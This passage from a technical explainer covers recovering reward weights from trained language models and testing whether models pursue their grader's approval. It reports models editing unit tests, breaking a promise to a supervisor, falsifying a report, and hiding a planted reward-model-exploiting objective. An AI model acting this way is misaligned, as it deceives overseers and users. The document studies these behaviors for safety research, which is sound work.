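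The bracketed term is the logarithm of the factor by which training changed the odds of the first response against the second. To calculate it, the investigator runs both responses through both models and adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens. The responses can come from any source, and the calculation works on any saved checkpoint.

Suppose β is 0.1 and a user asks for an opinion on a business plan. Training raises the probability of an agreeable answer from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers that of a critical one from 0.4 to 0.2. (Only very short answers have probabilities this high, but the arithmetic is the same for long ones.) The odds of the agreeable answer against the critical one rise sixfold, from 1:2 to 3:1. The reward for the agreeable answer is therefore higher by 0.1 × log 6, or about 0.18.

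The amplification method in the section on comparing outputs uses the same ratio of probabilities. When applied to whole responses at strength α, it gives the model that would be optimal for the recovered reward with a penalty of β/(1 + α), so α = 1 simulates halving the penalty. Goodfire's version works one token at a time and only approximates this.

An investigator who can sample from the models but can't see their probabilities has to count how often each kind of answer appears. This is less accurate because responses of the same kind earn different rewards, and training increases the frequency of the highest-reward ones most. If half of the flattering responses earn 0 and half earn 0.5, their average reward is 0.25, but with β at 0.1, the reward estimated from the rise in their combined frequency would be 0.43. A behavior can therefore look highly rewarded just because a few of the responses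 that show it scored highly.

### From reward gaps to component weights

The gap of 0.18 is a difference in the total. If the investigator can score the two answers with each component, they can try to work out the weights. Suppose the agreeable answer scores 1 point higher on user feedback and half a point lower on the primary component. Then

$$w_{\text{feedback}} - 0.5\, w_{\text{primary}} = 0.18$$

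One equation can't determine two weights, so the investigator needs a second pair of answers. The answers in this pair have equal feedback scores but differ by 1 point on the primary component, and training doubled the odds of the better one. The primary weight is therefore 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07, and the feedback weight is about 0.21. Both weights apply to raw scores, so they correspond to nominal weights rather than effective ones. If β is unknown, the investigator can't find either weight but still knows that feedback counts about three times as much per point as the primary component, because β cancels in the ratio.

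A third pair can test the whole calculation. If one answer scores a point higher than the other on both components, its reward should be 0.28 higher, and training should have multiplied its odds by about 17. If its odds only doubled, either training didn't reach the optimum or something besides these two components influenced training.

The method breaks down when the components always move together. Suppose that in every available pair, the answer with the higher feedback score has a primary score that is lower by half as much. Each pair then gives a multiple of the same equation, and all of these weights fit perfectly:

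| Primary weight | Feedback weight | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | The primary component has no influence |
| 0.07 | 0.21 | Feedback counts three times as much |
| 1 | 0.68 | The primary component counts more |

Near-perfect correlation is almost as bad. If the second pair differs by +1 on feedback and −0.4 on the primary component, the two equations differ only slightly, so an error of about 10% in one odds ratio can change the estimated primary weight from 0.07 to either 0.17 or −0.03. The investigator should therefore look for pairs that separate the components, such as two equally pleasant answers, only one of which is correct.

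### When training stops short of the optimum

Real training runs are often far from the optimum. DeepSeek reported a β of 0.001. At that setting, if one response earned 1 point more than another, the optimal model would multiply the odds of the better response by e¹⁰⁰⁰, a 435-digit number. If a model's share of correct answers instead rises from 50% to 99%, the odds increase by a factor of 99, and the formula gives a reward gap of about 0.005 rather than 1.

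Common responses usually move toward the optimum faster than rare ones, which distorts the ratios between reward gaps. If every pair had moved the same fraction of the way, only the scale would be wrong. In a simplified model where each response has its own adjustable score, a policy-gradient update changes that score in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage. If two responses have the same reward but probabilities of 40% and 1%, the first initially moves 40 times as fast, so the formula would wrongly assign it a higher reward. In a real network, responses share parameters, which blurs the effect. If a response never appeared in a rollout, its log-ratio is unrelated to the score a grader would have given it.

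Other features of the training also distort the result:

- Clipping holds back the tokens that have moved furthest, so it probably shrinks the largest gaps most.
- Dividing rewards by each group's standard deviation puts different prompts on different scales. A gap of 0.1 on a prompt where totals hardly vary can have as much effect as a gap of 1 where they vary widely.
- Replacing the reference model during the run lets changes accumulate. If each of 26 stages reached its optimum, as R1-Zero's schedule would allow, the log-ratio against the original model would be 26 times as large as the formula assumes.
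- Without a KL penalty, there is no β to put in the formula. The optimal model would give only the highest-scoring responses, and how far an actual model has moved toward that depends on the length of the run and the learning rate.

A different kind of error occurs when a habit learned on some prompts spreads to others. The formula would assign a reward to ChatGPT's goblin metaphors even on prompts without the Nerdy personality, where the Nerdy reward never applied. If the later model also went through supervised fine-tuning, the formula would count the resulting changes as reward too, because the log-ratio includes every change between the two copies.

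An investigator can't detect any of these errors from the log-ratio alone. For any β and any two models that give every response some probability, the second model would be the exact optimum for some reward, namely β times the log-ratio itself. The investigator needs outside evidence, such as component scores for more pairs than there are weights.

In one useful but untested comparison, the developer reuses the rewrites from the uplift tests. The developer calculates how the log-ratio differs between versions of a response with and without praise, then scores the same versions with every component. If the trained model favors the praise but no component does, the habit probably spread from other prompts, came from another stage of training, or accompanied something else that the graders rewarded.

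### Inverse reinforcement learning on language models

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior, as Ng and Russell define it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Sun and van der Schaar's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reviews its use in alignment and emphasizes building reward models from human data. To diagnose a blended reward, we instead infer the reward from the trained model's responses.

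In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover a reward function from two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, that they had trained to be less toxic. They used a maximum-margin method, which looks for a reward that scores preferred text above other text by as wide a margin as possible. Their reward was a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model, and the loss penalized it most when a toxic sentence outscored a non-toxic one.

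According to the abstract, the recovered rewards predicted human preferences with up to 85% accuracy. In the detailed results, they classified 84.15% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. But the training sentences were already sorted into toxic and non-toxic, so the researchers had given the method the distinction it was meant to find. Both recovered rewards were slightly more accurate than the reward model used in the original training. This suggests they learned about toxicity from the sorted sentences, because a faithful copy of that reward model would have repeated its mistakes, which a diagnosis needs to find.

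Joselowitz and colleagues also tested the recovered rewards by training new models on them. On one set of prompts, the smaller model's toxicity rate was 12.4% before reinforcement learning, 6.7% after training on the original reward and 6.2% after training on the recovered one. For the larger model the rates were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%, so the original training had barely changed the behavior the recovered reward was supposed to explain.

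Very different rewards fitted about equally well, which is the most important result for diagnosis. The researchers saved the reward after each of 60 passes through training. Eight of these rewards had an F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, above 0.80, but some mainly penalized toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded non-toxic ones. Part of the variation may be harmless, since adding the same number to every score doesn't change how any two outputs compare. Joselowitz and colleagues consider the variety a strength because a practitioner can choose the reward that suits the task, but someone trying to find out which reward a developer used can't choose on that basis.

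### Measuring how uncertain the recovered reward is

Several of the same researchers later tried to measure this ambiguity. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a probability distribution over possible reward weights instead of a single answer. For each prompt they take a response $o^+$ from the trained model and a response $o^-$ from the baseline, and assume

$$P(o^+ \succ o^- \mid \theta) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha\, \theta^{\top} [\phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-)]\bigr)$$

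Here φ turns a response into a list of features taken from a language model, θ contains the weights, α is a fixed scale, and σ converts the result into a probability. The method starts with a broad distribution over θ and updates it on five batches of pairs in turn.

On toxicity, the recovered reward scored the trained model's response higher in 75% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77% for an 8-billion-parameter one. On helpfulness, it did so in about 73% of pairs for both models. Even the true reward would not reach 100% on this test, because the baseline often writes an acceptable response and the trained model sometimes writes a worse one.

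Five rounds of updates made the distribution over weights far narrower than one round did. The log-determinant of its covariance, which measures its volume, fell from −196 to −897. Pairwise accuracy stayed about the same, at 76.0% after one round and 75.2% after all five, so a narrower distribution is not necessarily more accurate. In exact Bayesian inference, splitting the same data into five batches doesn't change the result, so any narrowing has to come from additional data or from the approximation.

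The approximation matters because it treats the uncertainties in the weights as independent. In the business-plan example, suppose the investigator initially expects each weight to be within about 1 of zero, and measures the gap of 0.18 to within 0.01. The correct uncertainty is then about ±0.45 for the feedback weight and ±0.89 for the primary weight, because the measurement determines only a combination of the two. An approximation like the one Bou and colleagues used would give ±0.01 and ±0.02. The investigator would be most overconfident when correlated components leave the weights undetermined.

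When Bou and colleagues trained a model on the reward recovered in the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the original reward did. Training on a recovered reward can therefore reveal errors that don't show up in its accuracy on existing responses.

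The researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and used uncertainty about the reward to identify the affected responses. This achieved an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, while a toxicity classifier did little better than chance. An investigator could use such uncertainty estimates to identify prompts where the recovered reward is too unreliable to explain the model's responses.

### Recovering more complicated rewards

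Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, come closer to the log-ratio formula but need only samples from the two models. They mix one response from the trained model with four from the baseline and train a network *R* to pick out the trained model's response:

$$P(\text{response } i \text{ is from the trained model}) = \frac{\exp R(x, y_i)}{\sum_j \exp R(x, y_j)}$$

By Bayes' rule, the correct probability is proportional to the ratio of the trained model's probability for the response to the baseline's. The network can do this task perfectly only if *R* equals the log of that ratio plus a term that depends on the prompt. In effect, the network estimates the log-ratio without using either model's probabilities.

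They tested the method on Llama 2 7B models trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and original rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the introduction says it was at least 0.89 in every case. The two rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs. The lowest figures were for ArmoRM, which combines several objectives, so it is the closest of the five to a blended reward. Beigi and colleagues compared only the total scores, and Bou and colleagues leave rewards with several objectives to future work, so neither study shows that an investigator can recover the weights in a blend.

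Average agreement is also a poor measure of how well a recovered reward handles rare behaviors. If goblins appear in one response in a thousand, the recovered reward could score every one of those responses wrongly and still agree with the original on 88% of pairs.

New models trained on the recovered rewards behaved much like the originals. When GPT-4 compared their responses, it preferred the new model's 46% to 49% of the time. In a separate comparison, DPO reproduced the original slightly better than training on a recovered reward did, at 49.6% against 48.1%. DPO treated the original model's responses as preferred to the baseline's and produced no separate reward model. Copying the behavior successfully is therefore weak evidence that the recovered reward correctly explains it.

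To make the recovered reward readable, Beigi and colleagues split it into features with a sparse autoencoder. They then looked for features with unusually large contributions on responses known to exploit the reward. For a reward biased toward length, they found 22 such features in four groups: verbosity, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. This step requires roughly 100 to 500 examples of the exploit, so the investigator must already know what it looks like. Reading the features with the largest contributions might reveal an unexpected exploit, but the reported tests all start from labeled examples.

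### What behavior leaves undetermined

Optimal behavior alone can't identify a unique reward, even with better algorithms and more data. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes the full set of rewards for which a given behavior is optimal, and that set always includes a reward of zero for everything, which makes all behaviors equally good.

The KL penalty helps recover the reward because, with a reward of zero, the optimal model would be the reference model. Any difference between the trained model and the reference model therefore rules out a zero reward. Rafailov and colleagues show that if β is known and training reached the optimum, the model determines the reward except for a term that depends only on the prompt. The missing term is harmless for single answers. In a long conversation, however, the model's replies influence what the user writes next, so an investigator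 who analyzes each reply separately can't tell whether the reward favored steering the user toward some topics over others.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what remains undetermined when an agent takes many steps. One possibility is *potential shaping*, which moves reward between steps:

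$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here *s* and *s′* are the situations before and after action *a*, γ discounts later rewards, and Φ is any function of the situation that is zero at the end. For text, each action is a token. Without discounting, the extra terms cancel over a complete response, except for one that depends on the prompt. So a reward that adds half a point for opening with praise and always subtracts it later produces the same model as one that does neither. If training made "Great" more likely as a first word, an investigator can't conclude that the reward gave points for the word itself, because "Great" may lead to continuations that score well.

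Chance outcomes add another ambiguity. Suppose an agent can ask the user for help, which earns 0.7, or run a program's tests, which pass half the time in training. Running the tests might earn 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail, or it might earn 0.5 either way. Both average 0.5 in training, so the agent should ask for help under either reward. If the tests always pass after release, the agent should run them under the first reward but still ask for help under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a reward can depend on what happens after an action, the recovered reward may be almost arbitrary wherever the new environment responds differently. They also show that an agent's behavior doesn't constrain the reward in situations the agent can't reach, so testing the agent in one setting may provide no information about its reward in another.

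These results all assume that the investigator knows how the agent turns a reward into behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They treat behavior as the output of a reward and a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into behavior. Any reward then fits any behavior, given a suitable planner. For example, someone who walks to a café every morning may want coffee and be good at getting it, or want to avoid coffee and be extremely bad at avoiding it.

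Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior doesn't identify its reward function. Reversing both the planner and the reward produces the same behavior and adds almost no complexity. Other absurd explanations are even simpler than the sensible one, such as a planner that produces the observed behavior regardless of the reward. Observing the agent in more situations doesn't necessarily help either, so the investigator has to assume something about the planner that the behavior can't establish.

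How serious this is depends on the question. If a developer wants to know what the reward favored, the planner is the training algorithm, which they know and can rerun on a candidate reward. The log-ratio formula already assumes a planner, because it assumes that training maximized the reward. If β were −0.1 instead of 0.1, the agreeable answer's advantage of 0.18 would become a disadvantage of 0.18, and only knowing how the model was trained rules this out.

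If the developer wants to know what the model pursues, the planner is whatever process inside the network turns a goal into text, and nobody knows how that process works. A model that gives in to a user's objections may be trying to please the user, or it may be trying to be accurate but trusting the user too much. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests that models of how people infer one another's goals could serve as a benchmark for learned rewards. Such a model would supply the missing assumption about the planner, but someone would still have to show that the assumption holds for a language model.

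A recovered reward summarizes the model's behavior on the prompts the investigator sampled. If an honest model and a reward-seeking one answer those prompts identically, fitting a reward to either model's answers will give the same result. More samples of the same kind would not distinguish the two models, but changing what each believes about its grader might.

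## Testing whether the model is pursuing its grader's approval

Training can't favor an honest model over one that is honest only to please its grader, because a competent grader gives both the same reward. The two may act differently once they believe that nobody is grading them or that the grader rewards something else.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines a model as *reward-seeking* to the extent that it has some internal notion of a grader and adapts its behavior to what it thinks will earn that grader's approval. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor after release. Reward-seeking can vary by task. A model might think about graders when it writes code, because unit tests scored its code in training, but not in casual conversation. The definition also leaves the motive open,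 since a model might want approval for its own sake or to avoid being modified.

Pursuing the grader's approval is different from reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by editing a unit test so that broken code passes. A model may have learned to skip difficult tests out of habit, without knowing that a grader exists. A reward-seeker may write excellent code for as long as it believes the grader wants it.

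The distinction affects whether a fix will last. Suppose a developer finds that a user-feedback component rewards flattery and corrects it. A reward-seeking model might learn only that this grader dislikes flattery, and keep flattering people wherever it expects a different judge. Højmark and colleagues cite some early evidence for this worry from a study by several of the same researchers, in which alignment training generalized much worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

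### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

To test for reward-seeking, the researchers change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behavior changes to match. They change the belief with *synthetic document fine-tuning*. A language model writes thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that all treat a certain claim as true. The researchers then train the model under study on these documents as ordinary text.

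Most of the claims concern coding style. In Python, a programmer can build a list with a one-line "comprehension" or with a for-loop, and both are correct. One of the invented documents says that solutions with comprehensions pass 96% of the grader's quality checks. The other two style choices are whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or let the program fail. The documents describe only what the grader rewards, because if they also showed models complying, the model might just imitate them.

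Instilling a single belief is not enough to show that a model is pursuing its grader's approval. If the model writes more comprehensions after learning that the grader likes them, it may be seeking that approval, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Early experiments ran into this problem. Models that the researchers had trained to please one particular authority changed their style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read about an invented EU regulation that favored comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions.

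The researchers therefore describe two authorities who disagree. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer for-loops. A second copy learns the reverse. Højmark and colleagues define the grader gap as

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here *f* is the feature, *G* is the grader and *D* is the opposing authority. The first term is how often the feature appears in responses from the copy that believes the grader prefers it, and the second is how often it appears in the other copy's responses. The table shows four invented models.

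| What the model does | Comprehensions if the grader prefers them | Comprehensions if users prefer them | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 70% | 40% | +30 points |
| Follows users | 40% | 70% | −30 points |
| Ignores both | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Gives both equal weight | 55% | 55% | 0 |

A gap of zero therefore doesn't show that the model ignores its grader. Comparing the grader with several opponents helps, so the researchers also use OpenAI's leadership and EU law, which serves as a control because it should matter little.

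Percentage-point differences are hard to compare when one rate is near 0% or 100%, so the main results use log-odds. A rise from 40% to 70% and one from 90% to 97% both multiply the odds by about 3.5, a log-odds gap of about 1.25.

### Trying the test on models with known preferences

Nobody knows in advance what an ordinary model pursues, so the researchers first tried the test on three models with known goals. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. For example, when the test set the grader against users, the grader-pleasing model's gap on comprehensions was 81 points in the grader's favor.

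On the other three sets of tasks, the gap for the user-pleasing model slightly favored the grader over users. The original gpt-oss-120b had favored the grader on all four sets, and the training moved the gap toward users on all four. So the test detected the direction of the change but identified the wrong authority on three sets. Højmark and colleagues attribute this error to the model, which had learned its preference less thoroughly than the other two. Whatever the cause, a change in the gap between two checkpoints is more reliable than the gap at a single checkpoint. Differences in how convincing the documents are for each authority could also bias a single measurement, but they should largely cancel when two checkpoints are compared.

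The fine-tuning also weakened the preference it was supposed to measure. The three models acted for their chosen authority on 67% to 72% of held-out tasks before fine-tuning and on 37% to 46% afterward, which was still about three times as often as they acted for either of the other two authorities.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, provided two models for a less artificial check. Both had been trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks scored by unit tests, and both had learned to edit the tests. The table shows the grader gap on comprehensions, averaged over the three opponents, with about 1,000 responses from each copy.

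| Model | Original | After training that rewarded hacking |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The difference between the two models matches Redwood's impression that the training had a stronger effect on gpt-oss-120b. But Kimi is not an OpenAI model, so documents about OpenAI's grader may have affected it less. The documents didn't cover editing tests, which suggests that the hacking models had become more responsive to graders in general. However, a model can reward hack without being reward-seeking, so these models can't serve as test cases with a known answer, as the three purpose-built models do.

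### The gap over o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested each copy on 14 sets of coding tasks, with about 300 responses per set.

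The grader gap, averaged over all 14 sets, grew against every opponent between the first and last checkpoints. The gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little. This suggests the model was becoming more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than to anyone with a stated preference.

The gap between the grader and users clearly grew on the short Python tasks, but it probably shrank on coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma. On ordinary agentic coding exercises, the estimated probability that the gap had grown was only 60% to 81%, depending on the opponent.

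For the overall average, the researchers put this probability at 1.000. That figure accounts for random variation in the responses they sampled but not in the fine-tuning, because they trained each copy only once. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rate of comprehensions stayed between 82% and 88%. Any two of these runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so the rate could vary more if the documents were independent. All the evidence on o3 also comes from a single reinforcement learning run.

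Another possibility is that later checkpoints were more likely to remember the documents while coding. On ten of the task sets, among the responses with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned the instilled preferences rose from about 1% to 11%. The researchers repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled a preference correctly, and the gap still grew. But this left very little data, at most 1.1% of the first checkpoint's responses on each of those ten sets.

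A bigger problem for the interpretation is that the models' reasoning almost never mentioned any authority except the grader on the four sets of tasks for which the researchers counted this. In one published transcript, the model's reasoning mentions that the grader prefers single quotes, but not that OpenAI's leadership prefers double quotes, and the model uses single quotes. A reward-seeking model might well recall the grader first. But coding tasks may also make a model more likely to recall graders than company executives, in which case it never chose between the two. The researchers suggest testing the grader's preferences against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely tied to coding, but have not yet run that experiment.

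### Honesty that depends on the grader

The researchers next instilled opposite beliefs about honesty in two copies of each checkpoint. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model can finish a coding task only by using a restricted tool. To get the access it needs, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise in about 300 attempts per copy.

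| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the model's odds of breaking a promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late one. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

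This is stronger evidence than the coding results that the model is choosing between authorities. In one transcript, the late checkpoint notes in its reasoning that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasons that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass, makes the promise and breaks it. Højmark and colleagues selected this transcript by hand, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

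Before the fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as the copy that learned that the grader rewards finishing the task. Learning this therefore changed little, and most of the 78-point gap came from the copy that learned the opposite. The model may already have believed that graders mainly reward finished tasks, which would be a reasonable conclusion from a run focused on capabilities. At the early checkpoint, both copies broke the promise much less often than the original. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the model more honest, whatever it believed about the grader.

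### Why the researchers don't put the belief in the prompt

The researchers also tried the much easier method of stating in the prompt that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer for-loops. Both the early and the late o3 checkpoints shifted toward the grader's preference, but the gap did not grow from the early checkpoint to the late one, and in many comparisons it shrank.

They conclude that prompts can detect reward-seeking but can't show whether it is increasing. Some models identify an open conflict between two authorities as a test. In one transcript, the model treats the stated grader preference as a trap and sides with OpenAI's leadership. The late checkpoint also followed instructions in prompts less reliably in general, which would reduce its gap for reasons unrelated to reward-seeking.

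These explanations are plausible, but part of the case against the prompt method is that it contradicts the trend the researchers expected and found with documents. Someone without that expectation would see only that the two methods disagree. The better argument for the documents is that models seldom seem to doubt them. A scan of about 80,000 responses from the fine-tuned models found only one in which the model considered that the instilled information might be false. But the scan can't detect doubts that a model keeps out of its written reasoning, and more capable models may be better at recognizing an implanted belief.

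### Signs of grader awareness during training

Developers can also look for thoughts about graders during training. In its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes early snapshots that speculated about a grader when nothing in the task explicitly mentioned one. Most of these cases involved operating software through a graphical interface, with hints such as a bare computer that had only one usable application.

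Such reasoning shows that the model is aware of the grader but often leaves its motive unclear. In one case, the model was adding a post to a company's social media scheduler and listed what the grader would probably check. The list matched the user's request, so a model trying only to satisfy the user could have made the same checks. A second case gives clearer evidence of motive. The user wanted a lesson to go live automatically on a date that had already passed. Instead of asking the user about the date, the model guessed that the grader's clock might be set earlier and considered how to satisfy the grader. Anthropic says these cases imply that the model, at that stage, prioritized appearing to succeed over actually succeeding.

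Anthropic saw no clear examples of this open reasoning in the final model, but a model may think about a grader without writing it down. To check, Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of rollouts from across training and recorded the model's internal activity at 50 random tokens in each. A network translated the activity at each token into a short description, and a language model judged whether the description was about a grader. In about 5% of rollouts, it found signs that the model was aware of a grader even though neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. A further check classed the awareness as exploitative, meaning that the model was adapting its behavior to game the grader, in 0.5% of all rollouts, including those where the prompt mentioned grading.

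Both numbers are very uncertain, as Anthropic acknowledges. If the model thought about a grader on 1% of the tokens in a rollout, a sample of 50 random tokens would have only about a 40% chance of including one of them. But if the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, false alarms alone would flag about 5% of rollouts. The reported 5% is also an average over training, so it doesn't show how aware of a grader the final model is.

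Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, which predates Opus 4.8, has a section on this kind of monitoring, and the monitoring continued with Claude Fable 5. According to Højmark and colleagues, Fable 5's card reports that the model's internal activity distinguishes easily exploited environments from others, and that this distinction and unspoken reasoning about graders both grew during training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward.

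That last result is closer to evidence of motive, because it shows that the representation affects what the model does. The lower reward is harder to interpret. When Anthropic suppressed directions in Opus 4.8 related to being tested, output quality fell, but it also fell when unrelated directions were suppressed. Such damage could lower the reward even of a model that isn't pursuing its grader's approval.

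Digital Applied (2026), a secondhand summary of the Fable 5 card, reports hidden awareness in about 24% of rollouts in coding environments with a high risk of grader hacking. Even if that figure is accurate, it can't be compared with the 5% for Opus 4.8, which covers all kinds of training tasks.

Outward behavior also can't show whether a model is seeking reward. Anthropic found about as little misaligned behavior in Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, as in Opus 4.8, but a reward-seeker that recognized the audit would also try to do well on it. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat the findings from both cards as evidence of grader awareness, not as measurements of reward-seeking.

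A model's written reasoning can fail to show what the belief test finds. In evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy a grader in 39% to 42%, so some of those actions came without written reasoning about graders. Each rate was nearly the same for the two checkpoints, even though they responded very differently to instilled beliefs about honesty.

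### From the grader to the components of a blend

The grader gap measures sensitivity to a grader in general, so it can't show which component of a blended reward matters to the model. The documents about coding style described a single OpenAI code grader. A model trained on a correctness check, a user-feedback model and a safety model might pursue approval from all three or only from the first. A developer could try teaching one copy of the model that the correctness check rewards comprehensions and the feedback model rewards for-loops, and teaching another copy the reverse. This would work only if the model distinguishes the two graders, which Højmark and colleagues did not test.

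Even if the gap is small, the blended reward may still be teaching the model to flatter, because a model can learn to do that without any concept of a grader. A small gap may not rule out reward-seeking either. The researchers had to adjust the documents and the training recipe extensively to get reliable results, and they say a null result on a new model could mean either that it isn't reward-seeking or that the setup was poor. Nearly all their tasks were also short and simple, and the models recalled the instilled beliefs less reliably in more complicated settings.

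If an uplift test shows that a component rewards flattery, the developer can run the belief test on flattery, much as the researchers did with honesty. One copy of the model would learn that the grader rewards praise while users want candor, and the other would learn the reverse. If both copies recall these beliefs during the task and still flatter equally often, the flattery probably doesn't depend on what the model believes about its grader. If the first copy flatters far more, correcting the component may stop the flattery only where the model expects the corrected grader to score it, so the developer would need to check the retrained model in situations that don't look graded.

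The researchers also suggest measuring the gap during training, because a sudden rise might mean a grader has begun to reward something the model regards as unintended. They have not tested this. Even if it works, the developer would need the reward log from that part of the run to find out which component had changed.

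## How well auditors find objectives planted on purpose

If an audit finds nothing wrong with a model, either the model is sound or the auditors missed something. Nobody knows for certain what there is to find in a real model, so to measure how often auditors succeed, researchers have to use models with behaviors planted on purpose. In an *auditing game*, one group plants a behavior in a model, and people who don't know what it is try to find it.

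### A model that plays to its reward model's biases

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a planted objective closely related to blended rewards. Their model exploited the biases of reward models and hid that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues describe three stages of training in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

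1. The model read synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the same ones that Kocher and colleagues later looked for with Diff Mining.
2. It learned to act on the biases, first by imitating responses that a model had written under special instructions, then through reinforcement learning.
3. It learned to resist attempts to make it reveal the objective.

One of the 52 supposed biases gave the model a reason to be secretive. According to the documents, reward models give extremely low scores to responses admitting that flaws in training may affect a model's behavior.

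The replication, built on Llama 3.3 70B, suggests that this kind of training produces a general objective rather than just a collection of habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues left five biases out of the second stage, so the model had read about them but had never practiced exploiting them. After that stage, the model exploited those five more often too.

Three of the four human teams in the original game found the objective. Kocher and colleagues note that not every team succeeded even after tens of researcher-hours. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 20% to 99%. Teams also differ in skill, so a game this small can't show how much each tool contributed.

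Unlike a human team, a language model can repeat an audit with no memory of the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent played the same game with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. It found the planted objective in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42%. Ten independent runs at 13% would include at least one correct answer about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to tell it apart from the wrong ones. Anthropic used this game while developing the agent, so both figures may be too high.

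A second agent wrote tests for behaviors that researchers had named in advance. Its tests correctly separated models with the behavior from models without it in 88% of runs. The tasks and models were different, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the gap fits a pattern in the rest of the evidence, where checking a suspicion is much easier than coming up with the right one.

The game is harder when the makers hide the objective better. Marks and colleagues had found two ways to get the model to reveal information it otherwise concealed. When they had it write the user's next message, 1.2% of samples revealed something about reward-model biases, and when they had it continue a text about "the assistant", 11.4% did. In the replication, both rates fell to near zero. Only the second drop is clear, because the replication used 100 samples per technique, and a true rate of 1.2% would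 produce no examples in 100 samples about 30% of the time.

### Which tools help an auditing agent

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 14 behaviors and 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. A blended reward could plausibly produce several of these behaviors, including flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, and hard-coding answers to test cases.

The researchers planted each behavior by training some models on 40,000 documents describing it and others to imitate 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also penalized confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary of the work that before this step, models that had learned from documents confessed on about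 51% of test prompts and those that had learned from conversations on about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses, and succeeded if any matched the planted behavior. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. Three of the tools prompt the audited model in unusual ways. One has it continue raw text outside any conversation, another has it write the user's message, and the third, *prefilling*, forces the first words of its answer.

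| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| One of the three unusual kinds of prompting | 34.5–35.0% |
| Raw text, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User messages, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

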